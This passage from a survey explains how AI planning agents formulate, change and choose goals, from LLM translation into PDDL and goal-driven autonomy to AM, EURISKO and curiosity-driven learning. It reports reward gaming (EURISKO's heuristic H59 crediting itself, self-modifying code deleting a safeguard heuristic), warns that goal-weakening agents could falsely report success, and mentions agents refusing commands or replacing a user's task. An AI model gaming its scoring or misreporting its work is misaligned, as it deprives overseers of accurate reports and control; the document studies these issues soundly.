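Large language models have learned a great deal of such everyday knowledge from their training text, so researchers now use them to turn orders into goals. *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) combines GPT-4 with a classical planner. A person supplies the action schemas and one sample problem in both English and PDDL. GPT-4 then translates a new problem into PDDL, including the objects, the initial state and the goal. The planner finds a plan, and GPT-4 translates it into English.

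They tried this on seven kinds of problem, with 20 problems of each kind. The table gives the percentage of problems for which each method found a correct plan, though not necessarily the shortest one. GPT-4 was given a sample problem in both cases.

| Kind of problem | GPT-4 plans by itself | GPT-4 translates, planner plans |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing cocktails | 0 | 100 |
| Blocks | 30 | 90 |
| Painting floor tiles | 0 | 0 |
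| Carrying objects between rooms | 50 | 100 |
| Storing crates | 25 | 85 |
| Building structures from blocks | 0 | 20 |
| Changing tyres | 15 | 90 |

Without the sample problem, the combined system solved no problems. In one blocks problem, GPT-4 made up a fact for an empty hand and omitted that the bottom block was on the table. Even with the sample, most failures came from faulty translations. In the floor-tile problems, for example, GPT-4 left out which tiles were connected, so the planner could not find a plan.

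That kind of failure is at least easy to notice. A well-formed but wrong translation is worse, because the planner will return a valid plan for something nobody asked for. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark to measure how often this happens. Of GPT-4o's translations, 94.4% were solvable but only 24.8% were correct.

Zuo and colleagues check whether a translation is correct by comparing it with a reference version. Two goals can look different but mean the same thing, because one may state facts that the other only implies. Their program therefore adds to each goal every fact that must hold whenever the goal is reached. It then turns both problems into graphs of objects and facts, and checks whether the graphs match. For a request such as "make a tower of height 3", which doesn't say which blocks to use, it accepts any choice of blocks. The same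 rule would accept all four answers to the red-and-blue order if the blocks' colours were part of the graph.

GPT-4o probably misunderstood the request less often than the 24.8% figure suggests. Many errors came from adding object types that the supplied PDDL did not use, and accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored the types. The model also had to translate the initial state, where a single missing fact makes the whole answer wrong.

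Running a planner on the translation catches some of these mistakes. According to *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026), it reliably exposes missing objects, misused facts and incomplete initial states if they make the problem invalid or unsolvable. But a planner can't detect a sensible-looking goal that differs from the request, because it has no access to what the person meant.

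*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) tests a goal while the model is still writing it. The method starts with a plan that is known to fulfil the request, and uses the plan checker VAL to test each partial goal against it. Adding a fact to a goal can only narrow the set of states that satisfy it, so if the plan's final state violates part of a goal, it will also violate the complete goal. The method is less useful outside a benchmark, because a system that already had the right plan would have little need for the goal.

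More recent results on translating goals alone are much better. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested six models from 2025 on 90 goals, most of them for testing video games. Employees of their company wrote the goals, more than half of which came from people who had never used PDDL. In this easier task, the models received the action schemas and a list of objects, and did not have to describe the initial state. They translated between 92% and 96% of the goals correctly.

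Half of the 90 goals had no correct translation, so the right response was to decline them. For example, "Eliminate a bot with a shotgun" can't become a PDDL goal if the description of the game doesn't include shotguns. Each model still produced a goal for between two and four of these 45. An earlier prompt, which lacked examples of why a goal might be impossible to express, led to many more such errors. Balyo and colleagues did not check whether the models gave good reasons for declining.

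One goal in the set was "build an army of 5 tanks", in a game where "tank" was deliberately ambiguous. Balyo and colleagues counted this goal as untranslatable, so a model that picked one kind of tank would have been wrong. Under the rule for "make a tower of height 3", the model could have picked any kind. Which rule fits depends on whether the person cares which kind they get, and often you can't tell that from the wording alone.

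Some designers prefer the model to guess. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026), the prompts for an "aggressive formalizer" warn the model that information may be missing and tell it to infer the rest. This lets the system continue, but the planner then treats the guesses as part of the request. The much older SHRDLU could ask what someone meant by "on top of", but Balyo and colleagues' prompt allows the model only to translate or decline. They name clarification as future work.

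## Choosing and changing goals while acting

The planners described so far keep a goal until it is met or they run out of plans. PLANEX could steer Shakey around a blocked door, but it could not decide that the robot should stop fetching boxes and deal with a fire. In a world that changes by itself, a goal may become impossible halfway through a plan, or something more urgent may come up. If a person is available, they can then type in a new goal.

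Often no operator is available to give an agent a new goal. An underwater vehicle, for example, may be out of contact for weeks, as Aha points out in *Goal Reasoning* (2018). He uses the term *goal reasoning* for an agent's continual reconsideration of its goals, which sometimes leads it to change them. An agent wouldn't need goal reasoning if its designers could write a function $F_g: S \to G$ that gave the right goal for every state it might meet, because it could just look the goal up. The methods below are for worlds too varied for a complete function of this kind, though each method still contains part of one.

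### Beliefs, goals and intentions

Georgeff and Lansky's Procedural Reasoning System (PRS) ran on Flakey, a later robot from the institute that built Shakey. *Reasoning and Planning in Dynamic Domains*, an account of that work, lists several faults in the older approach. Planning everything in advance takes too long when a robot has to act at once. Much of the necessary information also becomes available only during the task, just as a driver heading to the airport chooses a lane based on the traffic. Shakey, moreover, effectively could not respond to new situations and goals while it was driving from one place to another.

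PRS has four stores of information, three of which correspond to the terms in the name *belief-desire-intention* (BDI), which researchers use for agents of this type:

| Store in PRS | What it holds | BDI term |
|---|---|---|
| Database | What the system currently takes to be true | Beliefs |
| Goals | What the system is trying to bring about | Desires |
| Process stack | Procedures that it has started and not finished | Intentions |
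| Procedure library | Ways to reach a goal or respond to an event | (none) |

Each procedure has a condition that states when it is useful, and a body that states what to do. The condition can mention goals, beliefs or both, so a new belief can start a procedure even if nobody has asked for anything. The body consists mostly of subgoals, with loops and branches, and leaves the choice of exact actions until later. The system runs a simple cycle:

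1. Add new observations to the beliefs.
2. Find the procedures whose conditions match the current beliefs and goals.
3. Choose one and put it on the stack.
4. Carry out the next step, which may be an action or a new subgoal.
5. Go back to the beginning.

Suppose that the robot works on a space station and is on its way to fetch a wrench when one of the station's jets fails. The failure enters the database as a belief, and this belief matches the condition of an emergency procedure. PRS puts that procedure on the stack and works on it first. The wrench procedure is still there, so the robot can return to it afterwards. (Flakey had no arm at the time, so it could not have picked up the wrench.)

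A STRIPS goal could only be to make a fact true. A PRS goal can also be to test whether a fact is true, or to keep it true throughout some activity. A goal of keeping a fact true may never be finished, which suits a robot that has to run for months.

Intentions stop the agent from reopening every decision each time a sensor reading comes in. The BDI model broadly follows the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of human planning, in which existing plans also filter new options. Someone who has decided to catch the noon train doesn't usually consider lunch invitations for half past twelve. Similarly, an agent normally discards options that conflict with its intentions before spending time on them, unless an option is urgent enough to override the filter. In PRS, designers can write such policies as procedures about the system's own reasoning. One such procedure might choose between two applicable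 procedures, or determine that there is no time for further reasoning.

How firmly an agent should hold to its intentions depends on how fast its world changes. A robot that ignores the failed jet is too committed, but one that responds to every noise will never bring the wrench. PRS lets designers program how committed the agent should be, but they have to choose the level themselves.

### More goals than energy

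A rover on Mars has a different problem, because scientists want it to visit many more rocks than it has time or energy for. A classical planner is little help, since it tries to achieve the whole list and reports failure if it can't. Smith (2004), in *Choosing Objectives in Over-Subscription Planning*, looked for a way to choose the best part of the list. If $v(g)$ is the value of goal $g$, $G(\pi)$ is the set of goals that plan $\pi$ achieves, $c(\pi)$ is the cost of the plan and $B$ is the budget, the rover needs a plan that does the following:

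$$\text{maximise } \sum_{g \in G(\pi)} v(g) \quad \text{subject to } c(\pi) \le B.$$

*Effective Approaches for Partial Satisfaction (Over-Subscription) Planning* (van den Briel et al., 2004) addresses a version of partial satisfaction planning called *net benefit*, which subtracts the cost of a plan from the value of the goals it achieves, so both must be measured in the same unit.

In a simplified version of Smith's example, the rover can photograph rock 1, take a sample from it, and photograph rock 2. Each rock is 4 units of energy from the start, and the two rocks are 2 units apart. A photograph takes 1 unit and a sample takes 3. Each photograph has an invented value of 6, and the sample has an invented value of 2.

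| Experiments | Energy | Value | Value minus energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | 7 | 2 | −5 |
| Photograph 1 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Photograph 2 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Sample 1, photograph 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Photographs 1 and 2 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| Sample 1, photograph 2 | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| All three | 11 | 14 | 3 |

With 8 units of energy, both methods choose the two photographs. With 11 units, Smith's method adds the sample, because the rover has enough energy for it. The net-benefit method still leaves the sample out, because it would use 3 more units and is worth only 2. The better choice depends on whether the rover can save the energy for tomorrow.

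A rover with 8 units can take both photographs. The first uses 5 units from the landing point, and the second uses only 3 because the rover is already close to the other rock. A program that looks at the goals separately gets even this small problem wrong. It counts 5 units for each photograph, the amount each needs from the landing point, and concludes that the rover can take only one. The common methods for estimating the resources a goal needs also treat goals as independent, so they are poor guides to which goals to choose.

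Smith turned the choice into an *orienteering problem*, in which a salesman with a limited amount of petrol tries to collect as much prize money as possible from a set of cities. His program estimates the resources each experiment would use if the rover were already at the rock, then adds those needed to drive between rocks. It looks for a good route between the rocks and gives the goals to a planner in that order. The planner then handles details that the estimates leave out. For example, a sample and a close-up photograph both require the rover to extend its arm, so doing them together saves a step.

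Other interactions between goals need a bigger map. If a camera uses a lot of energy to warm up, the map needs two copies of every location, one with the camera on and one with it off. A second such instrument doubles the number again, so the method works only when a few facts account for most of the interaction between goals.

Smith tried an early version on simulated fields of 10 to 100 rocks. Building the map and finding a route took at most 0.3 seconds. The resulting plans were worth 10% to 30% more on average than those from a *greedy* method, which takes whichever goal looks best at the moment. The advantage disappeared when the rover had plenty of energy and was small when valuable rocks were close together.

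The values in these tests were random numbers, but on a real mission scientists have to supply them. Smith later argued in *Planning as an Iterative Process* that planning for rover missions should be part of a process that begins before people have settled the goals.

### When the world departs from the plan

An unexpected event, such as a storm at sea, may call for a goal that an agent wasn't given in advance. In *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010) presented ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events), an agent that adds such goals while it acts. They tested it in the TAO Sandbox, a simulator that Navy officers use for training, according to *Towards Research on Goal Reasoning with the TAO Sandbox* (Auslander, Molineaux and colleagues, 2009).

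In *goal-driven autonomy*, the planner returns a list of expectations along with the plan, one for the state after each action. The agent compares each expectation $x$ with the state $s$ that it actually observes. If both are lists of facts, the discrepancy is

$$d = (s \setminus x) \cup (x \setminus s),$$

that is, the facts that appear in one list and not in the other. If $d$ is empty, the agent goes on with its plan. Otherwise it looks for an explanation of the discrepancy, and the explanation may lead to a new goal.

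One of ARTUE's test scenarios begins with a ship carrying cargo. On the way, a severe storm arises and another ship starts to sink. Powell, Molineaux and Aha (2011), in *Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge*, give some of the facts and goals involved, from which the response to the storm can be pieced together:

| Stage | What happens in the storm |
|---|---|
| Expectation | The ship continues towards its destination in ordinary weather |
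| Discrepancy | The observed state contains `storm-signs` |
| Explanation | A storm is approaching |
| New goal | `sheltered(ship1)` |
| Goal management | Shelter is more important, so delivering the cargo has to wait |

When the storm has passed, the ship can go back to delivering its cargo. If another ship needs help at that moment, the first ship should help before continuing its delivery.

A replanner also detects when the world departs from its expectations, but it always makes a new plan for the old goal. In the storm, it would look for another route to port. *Goal-Driven Autonomy for Responding to Unexpected Events in Strategy Simulations* (Klenk, Molineaux and Aha, 2013) compared ARTUE with a replanner and with a planner that planned only once, in two simulators. ARTUE did better in scenarios that required reasoning about things it couldn't see, and in those that offered opportunities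 outside its mission. In the 2010 tests, Molineaux and colleagues found that each of ARTUE's components contributed to its performance.

McKenney and Ruml (2023), in *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA*, think this is weak evidence for a separate goal-reasoning component. They point out that an engine stops working without its carburettor, but fuel injection may still be better. They gave a simulated Navy ship a single goal, to keep its total cost low. Moving added 1, a hit on a cargo ship added 20 and the loss of one added 80. A hit on the agent's own ship added 10, and its loss added 40.

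The agent could see submarines only in neighbouring squares, so it used a method called *hindsight optimisation*. It made up $N$ possible worlds that fitted its observations, then planned in each as if that world were the real one. For every action $a$ it calculated the average

$$Q(a) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl[c(s_i,a) + V(s'_i)\bigr],$$

where $c(s_i,a)$ is the immediate cost of the action in world $i$, and $V(s'_i)$ is the lowest cost that the planner could find for the next few steps. The agent took the action with the lowest average and then repeated the whole calculation.

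McKenney and Ruml tested the agent in 200 random worlds on a 7-by-7 grid. For each decision, it used 30 imagined worlds and planned five steps ahead. Its costs were lower than those of a ship that patrolled in a fixed rectangle and those of a ship that also moved to protect cargo ships after an attack. Only a planner that could see every submarine did better. The agent also started to patrol without being given a rule or goal for patrolling.

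This is a good argument that changing goals doesn't require a separate component, but it doesn't show that ARTUE's way is worse, because McKenney and Ruml did not run ARTUE in their world. Their grid was small, and the world did not change while the agent calculated. They also had to assign a value to each ship, so their method replaces rules about goals with values for outcomes. This lets the planner weigh combinations of events that nobody wrote a rule for.

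### Postponing, weakening and dropping goals

Basic goal-driven autonomy is better at adding goals than at revising them. Aha's group therefore developed the Goal Lifecycle, a more detailed scheme that records how far the agent has got with each goal and what it may do when progress stops. They used it in a simulated disaster, where a program directed two vehicles to search an airport and two office buildings for an important person.

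Each survey in that program has a deadline and a limit on the remaining uncertainty, which the program measures as the length of search path still to cover. It predicts how fast this length should shrink. If a vehicle falls behind the plan's worst case, the program can adjust the plan, make a new one or postpone the survey. If the vehicle has broken the goal's own limits, such as the deadline, the program drops the goal as failed. In simulations, these options allowed the program to complete more goals under changing conditions.

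An agent can also change a goal into a similar one that is easier to reach. According to Aha, Michael Cox has described this with a function that takes the present state and goal and returns a goal, which may be new:

$$\beta(s,g) \to g'.$$

If somebody takes c away from the three blocks, $\beta$ might change the goal from a three-block tower to a two-block one. *MIDCA* (Cox, Alavi and colleagues, 2016) describes a system with two cycles. One deals with the world and generates goals, while the other monitors the system's own reasoning and can change those goals.

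An agent's ability to weaken its goals needs limits. If it may replace any difficult goal with an easier one, it can report success every time, and the person who wanted a three-block tower won't know the goal changed unless the agent also reports that.

### Goals from drives

ARTUE waits for a discrepancy, but an agent can also need a new goal when everything is going to plan. For example, its battery runs down exactly as expected, and at some point it has to recharge. A *motivated agent* has a set of built-in drives that create goals as circumstances change. In a simple design, each drive $i$ has a strength $m_i(s)$ that depends on the state, and a threshold $\theta_i$. The agent adds the goal $g_i$ when

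$$m_i(s) > \theta_i.$$

Suppose a delivery robot measures its need for energy as 100 minus its battery percentage, with a threshold of 70. When the battery falls below 30%, the robot adds the goal of being at its charger. It can also use the size of the need to rank this goal against others. At a need of 71, it might finish a nearby delivery first, but at 90 it should probably go straight to the charger.

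A threshold on the present state can trigger a goal too late. If the robot needs 35% of its battery to reach the charger but sets out with less, it will stop on the way. It would do better to apply the threshold to the battery level it predicts for the end of its next delivery. In *Goal creation in motivated agents* (1994), Norman and Long described an agent that creates goals both in reaction to a situation and in anticipation of one. They directed the agent by motives rather than a list of top-level goals, so that it would create and rank different goals at different times.

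Alexandra Coddington's MADbot, which Aha mentions among the forerunners of his group's work, likewise generates goals from a model of its motivations. In Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno's framework, all agents have goals, but an agent is autonomous only if it also has motivations from which it generates them. Later researchers based drives on the agent's learning progress, which gives it a reason to practise when it has no bodily need to meet.

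Aha's group combined drives with goal-driven autonomy in a program that controls uncrewed aircraft in simulated air combat. The program scores from 0 to 1 how well the current situation satisfies each of several desires, such as keeping its aircraft safe or disrupting the enemy's movements. A goal is a set of preferred scores. The program reconsiders its goal when, for example, a missile approaches, fuel runs low or a better target appears.

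In 200 simulated battles between teams of four, the program won 165 and lost 5 against one that former fighter pilots had helped to design. Those figures don't isolate the effect of changing goals, because the two programs differed in many other ways. Comparisons with simplified versions of the same program are more informative. The full program won 127 battles and lost 50 against a version with all its main components simplified. It also did significantly better than versions with only one simplified component, including one with a simpler goal manager.

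### At sea and in space

The same group put goal-driven autonomy on a real underwater vehicle, a 19-kilogram Iver2. Its mission was to travel to a starting point, survey a region as it would when searching for mines, and return. During the survey it received signals from a simulated surface ship. If it detected only engine noise, it inferred that a vessel was nearby and continued the survey. If it also detected sonar pings, it classified the vessel as hostile, and a rule added the high-priority goal of retreating to a safe point. When the pings stopped, it resumed the survey.

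The vehicle's software responded correctly in all 25 simulated trials and in all six trials with a real vehicle in Chesapeake Bay, half of which included a hostile ship. In the bay trials, the other ship and its sonar were still simulated, and the water was calm. The trials therefore show that the whole cycle can run on a small vehicle's computer, but they are much weaker evidence that the vehicle would recognise a real threat. *A Goal Reasoning Model for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* describes a later design that adds the question from Smith's rover. In its experiment, some methods for ordering the goals traded lower costs against higher rewards in real time.

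Spacecraft are often out of contact too, and some have chosen observation goals on actual missions. In the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, software on NASA's EO-1 satellite examined its pictures for events such as volcanic eruptions and floods. When it found one, it could add the goal of photographing the place again and rearrange later observations to make room. On Mars, a program called AEGIS finds rocks in pictures a rover has just taken and picks targets for the rover's instruments, using criteria from the mission's scientists. Without such a program, the team must either wait for the pictures to reach Earth before choosing a target or use *blind targeting*, which means pointing the instrument in a fixed direction and hoping something interesting is there.

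### Who writes the list

The EO-1 software could decide to take another picture of a volcano, but it could not start monitoring shipping on its own. All the systems in this section have a similar limit. People wrote the conditions for Flakey's emergency procedures, the rule that sonar pings mean retreat, and the drives of the motivated agents. Powell and colleagues acknowledge that ARTUE cannot respond properly to a new kind of situation if nobody has written a rule for it.

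T-ARTUE was designed to reduce this work by learning its rules from an expert. In an unfamiliar situation, it asks the expert for a goal and stores the answer with a description of the state. After several similar cases, it looks for facts that they share. It may then propose a rule, such as seeking shelter when there are signs of a storm, which the expert can confirm or reject. The expert can also make corrections later, for example by pointing out that a helicopter's position is irrelevant to seeking shelter.

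After 5 training runs in a submarine hunt and 15 in the storm scenario, T-ARTUE performed at least 90% as well as ARTUE with its hand-written rules. It needed an average of 26.9 questions for the submarine hunt and 11.2 for the storm. When Powell and colleagues then removed the corrections, an early mistake could lead to catastrophic failure because the questions alone did not reveal it. The "expert" in these tests was a program that always gave the right answer, and a human expert would presumably be less reliable. T-ARTUE learns when to adopt a goal, but its planner still determines which types of goal it can accept.

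Letting people control the list also makes the agent more predictable. Aha calls goal reasoning "inherently dangerous if not properly constrained" and wants guarantees that an agent's new goals will fit its operator's intentions. Most such agents follow commands and consider other goals only when they can't reach the operator. In the group's disaster-response design, software builds each vehicle's controller from a formal specification, which the controller is guaranteed to satisfy. For instance, the specification can require a vehicle to have enough fuel before it pursues a goal.

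But a list limits only *which* goals an agent can adopt. If the underwater vehicle mistakes a harmless sound for sonar, it will retreat as designed and leave the survey unfinished. Strict obedience can also be a mistake. Aha argues that agents should sometimes object to a command or refuse it, for example when they have information the operator lacks or notice that somebody is in danger. Such an agent would be harder to predict, and Aha expects that its refusals could raise or lower an operator's trust.

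An agent that uses a language model can work without the list, because the model can write down a goal that none of the agent's designers thought of. The agent that Nachkov and colleagues built in 2025 could even replace a task its user had given it. Designers don't have to write triggers for an agent like this, but they also can't review all its possible goals before they switch it on.

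## Deciding which task is worth doing

An agent that can formulate almost any goal still has to choose which one to pursue. Douglas Lenat faced this problem at Stanford in the mid-1970s with AM, a program that explored elementary mathematics without a theorem to prove or a problem to solve. Lenat (1976) reports that AM had a few thousand possible tasks at any moment, of which typically only about six would seem sensible to a person watching.

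### AM's agenda

AM started with 115 concepts, such as set, union and equality, and about 250 rules of thumb, or *heuristics*. Each concept had about 25 slots for its definition, examples, generalisations and so on, most of which were blank. A typical task was to fill in or check one of a concept's slots, for instance "fill in examples of primes". While doing a task, AM might create a new concept or generate further tasks.

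AM kept the proposed tasks on a list called the *agenda* and always did the top one. A heuristic that proposed a task had to attach a reason, with a rating between 0 and 1000. One heuristic looked for conditions that are rarely true. When AM tested 244 random pairs of lists for equality, only 2 pairs were equal, so this heuristic proposed finding a looser version of equality. It set the rating at three times the ratio of failures to successes, or 3 × 242/2 = 363.

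Several heuristics could propose the same task for different reasons. If $R_i$ are the ratings of the reasons, and $W_A$, $W_F$ and $W_C$ are the worths of the action, the slot and the concept, the task's priority was

$$\min\left(1, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i R_i^2}}{1000}\right) \times (0.2\,W_A + 0.3\,W_F + 0.5\,W_C).$$

In Lenat's example, the task of checking examples of primes has four reasons, rated 200, 300, 200 and 500. These ratings give a first factor of 0.648. The action "check" has a worth of 100, the slot "examples" 700 and the concept "primes" 800, which makes the second factor 630. The priority is the product of the two factors, 408. This number also determined how much time and memory AM would spend on the task before giving up.

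### From equality to prime numbers

AM had no concept of number at the start. Its search for a looser version of equality led to "same size", which is true of any two lists of equal length. AM then looked for a standard form in which lists of the same size would be identical, and found one by replacing every element with the same symbol. A list of three things becomes three identical marks, and these rows of marks served as numbers. Addition and multiplication followed from operations on them, and the inverse of multiplication led to divisors. From there, AM went on as follows:

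| Task | One of AM's reasons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 65: Find examples of divisors | Multiplication, a related concept, had become interesting | 26 examples, such as 1, 2, 3 and 6 for the number 6 |
| 66: Look at numbers with very few divisors | Extreme cases are worth looking at | Only 1 has a single divisor; 24 numbers with two divisors; 11 with three, all of them squares |
| 67: Take the square roots of numbers with three divisors | Nothing had suggested that they would be squares | Every root has exactly two divisors |
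| 79: Look for patterns in the ways to factorise a number | Factorising is related to divisors | Every number can be factorised into primes |
| 80: Look at these prime factorisations | They should reveal a lot about primes and multiplication | Every number above 1 has only one |

After task 67, AM raised the worth of "numbers with two divisors" from 100 to 600, and the user named them primes. In task 80, AM arrived at the unique factorisation theorem, though it had only checked examples and could not prove it. It also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but predicted it would be "cute but useless". Because AM had found the primes through divisors, one of its rules favoured conjectures that linked primes with multiplication or division, and Goldbach's conjecture is about addition.

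In *Results* (1976), a chapter of the thesis, Lenat reports experiments in which he interfered with AM's task ranking. When he set every concept's initial worth to 200, AM made much the same major discoveries in the same order but took about three times as long. The worths gradually became more accurate, because overrated concepts proved boring and AM eventually explored the underrated ones. AM also took about three times as long when it chose at random from the top 20 tasks. Its performance collapsed only when it kept every proposed task, however poor, and chose among all of them at random. Lenat concluded that limiting which tasks get onto the list matters more than putting them in exactly the right order.

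Most of AM's judgement therefore came from the heuristics that proposed tasks, all of which Lenat had written. He says that AM received no help from the user during its best run, but the log of that run shows that the user gave it efficient methods for finding square roots, factorisations and divisors. He estimated that a typical run of about 200 tasks produced 25 very good concepts, 100 acceptable ones and 60 that were a waste of time.

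### The heuristic that took the credit

AM made fewer and fewer discoveries as it moved further from its starting concepts. Lenat thought this was because it could not invent heuristics for the new fields it reached. In his next program, EURISKO, heuristics were concepts like any other, each with its own worth, and other heuristics could modify them.

*EURISKO* (1983) describes a program of the same name, which Lenat applied to eight subjects, including the design of computer chips and of fleets for the science-fiction war game Traveller. EURISKO's fleet won the game's national tournament in 1981, and a new fleet won in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. Most players in 1981 brought about 20 large ships with huge guns. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Some of its ideas exploited loopholes in the rules. For example, a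 hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO put 101 people on ships that needed 99, and the first hit still left enough crew. Lenat checked the results about every 12 hours of running time, removed heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded good ones. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the first win and the program 40%.

EURISKO's own scoring also had a loophole. One of the first heuristics it created, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat could not see why at first, but he eventually found that whenever a new conjecture received a high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

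EURISKO generated many variants of its heuristics and favoured those with a high worth, so a variant could do well either by making discoveries or by changing who got the credit for them. This trick could therefore arise without anyone designing it. The heuristics could rewrite the program's code, including any ordinary safeguard, so Lenat had to put a small part of the code beyond their reach. Another heuristic was a rule for deleting every heuristic the machine had created, but it was one of the first that EURISKO deleted.

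### Why AM appeared to work

In a paper on research methods, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used Lenat's earlier program, AM, as an example when they argued that much AI research consisted of building large, impressive-looking programs without always saying clearly what theory the programs embodied. This gave later researchers little to build on. They found AM's performance impressive but its techniques "somewhat obscure". Lenat agreed with the general lesson. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich later called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain its successes and failures. Lenat had run quite a few experiments that varied AM's ranking, concepts and heuristics, but they didn't vary the language in which it wrote its concepts.

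In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown attributed much of AM's success to the way it represented concepts, an explanation Lenat had already given in his paper on EURISKO. AM defined each concept with a short Lisp program and often made new concepts by altering these programs. For instance, its definition of a set of sets checked that something was a set and that each of its members was a set. Replacing "set" with "list" throughout gave the definition of a list of lists, which is also a reasonable mathematical object.

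Small changes worked well because Lisp is closely tied to mathematics, so a short piece of Lisp often defines something mathematically useful. Later in a run, AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and changing them seldom produced anything worthwhile. Heuristics were even harder to improve this way because many had a condition or an action more than a page long. EURISKO began to produce good heuristics only after Lenat divided them into many specialised slots, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. Haase (1987) likewise argued in *Discovery Systems* that such programs need a notation whose form is closely tied to its meaning.

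This makes AM's ability to select interesting concepts look less impressive. A program can seem good at selecting them if most of what it can easily generate is interesting anyway, and the choice of Lisp and set theory largely ensured this for AM.

### Curiosity and random noise

Lenat wrote the rating formula for each of AM's heuristics by hand. A more general approach scores an activity by how it affects the agent's own predictions. In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed giving a learning agent a second component, a model that predicts what the agent will observe next. If $\hat{s}'$ is the predicted state and $s'$ the one that the agent observes, the agent receives the reward

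$$r = \lVert s' - \hat{s}' \rVert^2.$$

The agent is rewarded for going where its model makes large errors, because those errors mean the model has something to learn there. As the model improves, the reward shrinks and the agent moves on.

Rewarding prediction error works only if the model can improve. Suppose a robot hand can either stack blocks or roll a block with three red faces and three white ones. The model records red as 1 and white as 0. After enough practice, it predicts the results of stacking almost perfectly, and the reward for stacking falls to about zero. For the rolling block, the best possible prediction is 0.5, which always leaves a squared error of 0.25, so the hand will end up rolling the block forever. Researchers now call this the *noisy-TV problem*, because a television showing random static would also keep such an agent watching.

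The remedy is to reward a *fall* in the error. The error for the rolling block stays at 0.25, so there is no progress and no reward. Schmidhuber described a version of this idea in another paper the same year.

In 2007, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner pointed out a flaw in the naive version. If the robot compares its latest error with the one just before, it can appear to improve by switching from rolling to stacking, so it could collect rewards indefinitely by alternating between the two. Their method, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, instead compares errors in similar situations. It divides the robot's possible situations and actions into regions, gives each region its own predictor, and splits a region once it contains enough examples. The robot then mostly chooses actions in the region where the error is falling fastest. They tested this on a robot dog on a play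 mat, with a toy to bite, a toy to hit and another robot to make sounds at. The dog tended to start with simple activities and move on to more complex ones.

### Progress over two time windows

The same idea works for goals if the agent measures its success rate instead of its prediction error. What the agent would like to know is how much it will improve by practising a goal. It can't observe this in advance, so most methods assume that recent progress will continue. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, describe a common way to measure it. The agent keeps the results of its last $2M$ attempts at goal $g$, where $o_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and compares the older half with the newer half:

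$$LP(g) = \left| \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=M+1}^{2M} o_i - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} o_i \right|.$$

With the absolute value, a falling success rate counts as much as a rising one, so the agent returns to a skill that it is forgetting. It then samples goals in proportion to their *learning progress*. To keep checking the others as well, it spends a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its attempts on goals chosen uniformly from the whole set $G$:

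$$P(g) = \frac{\varepsilon}{|G|} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{LP(g)}{\sum_{h \in G} LP(h)}.$$

Suppose that the robot hand has four goals, that $M$ is 10 and that $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. The results are invented:

| Goal | Successes in older 10 | Successes in newer 10 | Measured progress | Share of next attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put one block on another (mastered) | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5% |
| Lift a block that is glued to the table (impossible) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% |
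| Roll the block so that red is on top (random) | 4 | 7 | 0.3 | 39% |
| Build a three-block tower (improving) | 2 | 6 | 0.4 | 51% |

The formula spends few attempts on the mastered and impossible goals, which a learner that picked goals uniformly would attempt half the time. But it spends 39% of attempts on rolling the block, which the hand can't get better at. The hand's true success rate at rolling was 50% throughout, and the rise from 4 to 7 successes was luck.

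Luck of this kind is common. With windows of 10 attempts, a goal with a constant success rate of 50% shows progress of 0.3 or more about a quarter of the time, and 0.18 on average. Collecting more windows doesn't lower this average, because taking the absolute value counts both lucky and unlucky streaks as progress. A goal whose success rate really rises from 20% to 30% shows an average of 0.17, so the agent can't tell this slow learning from luck with the rolling block.

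Longer windows help. With 100 attempts in each, the average for the rolling block falls to about 0.06. But the agent then needs 200 attempts at a goal to fill two windows, and it may have mastered the goal by then. Some other methods select tasks of middling difficulty instead of measuring progress, so they would give the rolling block top priority.

### Learning from failed attempts

Choosing a good goal doesn't help much if the agent never reaches it and so never receives a reward. An agent with many goals can get around this by using a *goal-conditioned* policy, which takes the goal as a second input. Each goal also has its own reward function, as Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*.

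Suppose that the hand tries to put a on b but drops it on c. The attempt earns no reward for `on(a,b)`. However, the same movements would have been a success if the goal had been `on(a,c)`. The agent can therefore store the attempt twice:

| Stored attempt | Goal | Reward at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Original | `on(a,b)` | 0 |
| Relabelled copy | `on(a,c)` | 1 |

The relabelled copy contains true information about how to reach `on(a,c)`, because the way blocks move doesn't depend on the goal the hand was given. Because one policy handles all the goals, what it learns about putting block a on block c can also help it put a on b.

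Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced this method in 2017 as *hindsight experience replay*. One of their tests used a row of bits, each 0 or 1. The agent could flip one bit at a time and received a success signal only when the whole row matched a target. A standard learner solved rows of up to 13 bits, but it almost never hit the target by chance in longer rows and so failed to learn. With relabelling, it solved rows of up to 50 bits.

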